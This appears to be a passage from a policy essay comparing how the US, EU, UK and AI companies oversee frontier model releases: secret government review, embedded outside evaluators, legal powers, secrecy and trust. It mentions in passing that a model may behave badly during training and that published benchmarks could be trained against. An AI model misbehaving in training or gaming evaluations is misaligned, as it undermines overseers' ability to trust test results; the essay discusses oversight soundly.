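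The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) gives its reasons for suing, which include the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework itself takes up seven of those pages. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

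In some ways, this arrangement fits public opinion better than the accord does. The government can stop a release, which 80% supported in principle, and the NSA is probably better than most outsiders at judging whether a model is good at hacking. But Americans who support a government power to block dangerous systems don't necessarily support secret rules for using it. The arrangement also lacks an independent check on the government's reasons.

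### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given outside evaluators closer access to their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations also publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

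Evaluators with employee-like access can talk to engineers and read internal results, so they are more likely to learn that a model behaved badly during training. METR relies largely on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Examiners have much more power over a bank than METR has over Anthropic, because they work for public authorities that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. But METR can tell the public more, since bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential.

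The value of this openness depends on how companies limit publication. Readers could more easily tell a justified redaction from a self-serving one if evaluators marked every redaction and stated whether they agreed with it. Delay can also make a report less useful, even if its text is unchanged. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a report that arrives three months late is useful for only a month.

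Neither arrangement lets evaluators stop a release, and both depend on an agreement that the company could decline to renew after a harsh report, though doing so would probably hurt its reputation somewhat.

### Public bodies in Europe and Britain

The European Union has put more of its system into law. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. From August 2026, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

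A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies, advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert if a model seems to pose a systemic risk. The panel can therefore raise concerns that companies would rather avoid, while a public authority decides how to respond. People favoured a similar division of work in Bertsou's European experiment, where experts had their clearest advantage in designing and overseeing policy.

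However, the EU has not settled how much danger is acceptable. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office. It then releases the model without waiting for approval. Under this system, Americans who wanted independent review before deployment would get a law requiring companies to assess the risks, but not necessarily an independent verdict on every model. Much of what companies tell the AI Office is also confidential, so citizens may learn about a serious disagreement only if it ends in a fine or a recall.

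Britain's AI Security Institute has strong technical staff but no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. It is part of a government ministry and taxpayers fund it, so it does not need fees from the companies it evaluates. The institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but published their joint reports only afterwards, in late 2024.

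Being close to ministers gives the institute access to secret information about threats, which a university laboratory would lack. It also lets ministers change the institute's priorities. In February 2025, they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. Parliament did not have to vote on the change, because no law defines what the institute must do.

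The five arrangements divide the work very differently.

| | White House Accord | American access framework | Embedded evaluators | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The companies | The government, in secret | Evaluators, within an agreed scope | EU law, the code and each company's risk criteria | The institute, for its own tests |
| Who decides on release? | The company | The company, under government pressure | The company | The company, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | The company |
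| Who checks? | An auditor hired by the company | Government agencies | Outside specialists | The AI Office, with the scientific panel's advice | The institute's staff |
| Who pays the checkers? | The company | Taxpayers | Varies; largely donors for METR | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| What can the public see? | The pledges and deadlines | Very little | Reports, with redactions | The rules and formal penalties, but few test results | Selected reports |
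| Who can be removed for failure? | The auditor, by the company | Officials, by the president | The evaluator, if the company ends the agreement | The Commission, by the European Parliament | Ministers, by the prime minister or voters |

The last row matters because people who cannot check a decision may still want someone to answer for it. European and British voters can eventually punish the politicians in charge, but few will choose a party because of a mistake in an AI evaluation. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, which is too drastic a penalty for most failures. In the American framework, outsiders may not know which official approved a model.

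### What should stay secret

Some secrecy protects the public. If the NSA published its benchmarks, a company could train its model to pass them without making it safer, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency had found. Companies also have a fair claim to protect their research, since rivals could otherwise copy work that cost billions of dollars.

Bot Mutiny reports that the American government gave similar reasons for withholding its documents. The government told Protect Democracy that releasing them could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. These claims may be true. A group that hopes to use a stolen model, for instance, would benefit from a list of every organisation with early access.

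There is also a serious case for speed. A model that can break into well-defended networks may become dangerous to the public within hours of release. No legislature can debate each model in that time, and a regulator that has to hold a hearing first may act too late. An official with classified evidence of an imminent attack should not need to publish that evidence before taking the model offline.

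But some rules can be public even when evidence and tests must stay secret. Examination boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal. An AI framework could likewise state which models it covers, who makes the decision, how long a review may take and what a company can do if it disagrees. An attacker would learn little from any of this. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

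It is harder to decide how much of the list of trusted partners to publish. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. Keeping the whole list secret makes such favouritism hard to detect, but publishing every name might help attackers. The government could publish the criteria for joining and let a small cross-party committee of Congress inspect the names.

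The government can also disclose its use of emergency powers in stages. The Center for American Progress recommends that Congress allow the government to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. For example, an official could block a model for 14 days on classified evidence but would have to persuade a judge in a closed hearing to extend the block. After a few months, the government would publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could. The 14-day limit would keep a wrongly blocked company from losing more than two weeks, and later publication could expose an official who had invented a danger.

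### Earning trust and looking trustworthy

A company's promise is useful evidence that it is careful only if a careless company would be much less likely to make it. Suppose 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would sign a pledge to hire an auditor. A signature would then multiply the odds that a company is careful by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90). Now suppose 60% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones would let an auditor publish an unfavourable verdict and promise to hold back the model until they had fixed the problem. That commitment would multiply the odds by six. Economists call this a costly signal, because companies with something to hide would lose more by making it.

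By this measure, the accord has so far given little reason for trust. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is easy, and the public will not know whether the auditor can do the job well. The accord would give more reason for trust if a company published a critical audit or delayed a profitable model because of one. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports is already better evidence because it exposes the company to criticism it cannot fully control. OpenAI's agreements do this too, although its right to ask for delays makes them weaker evidence.

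A law can also restrain companies that would never accept limits voluntarily. The EU's fines give a company a reason to act safely whether or not it cares about safety. Their effect depends on whether the Commission uses them against large companies, including those that another government wants to protect.

The American access framework has the opposite problem from the accord. The government has shown that it can keep a powerful model from the public, so its review clearly has consequences. But from outside, the June withdrawal would look much the same whether officials had found a real danger, misunderstood a test or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The NSA's work may be excellent, but people have little evidence that they can trust it.

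The label "independent" could easily mislead the public. Pollsters have found that people favour "independent experts", so the accord's "independent external auditor" may sound like what they asked for. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is harder to describe but gives evaluators much stronger protection. A citizen could tell the two apart by asking what happens when an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous. If the report goes only to the company that wants to sell the model, the evaluator's independence gives the citizen little assurance.
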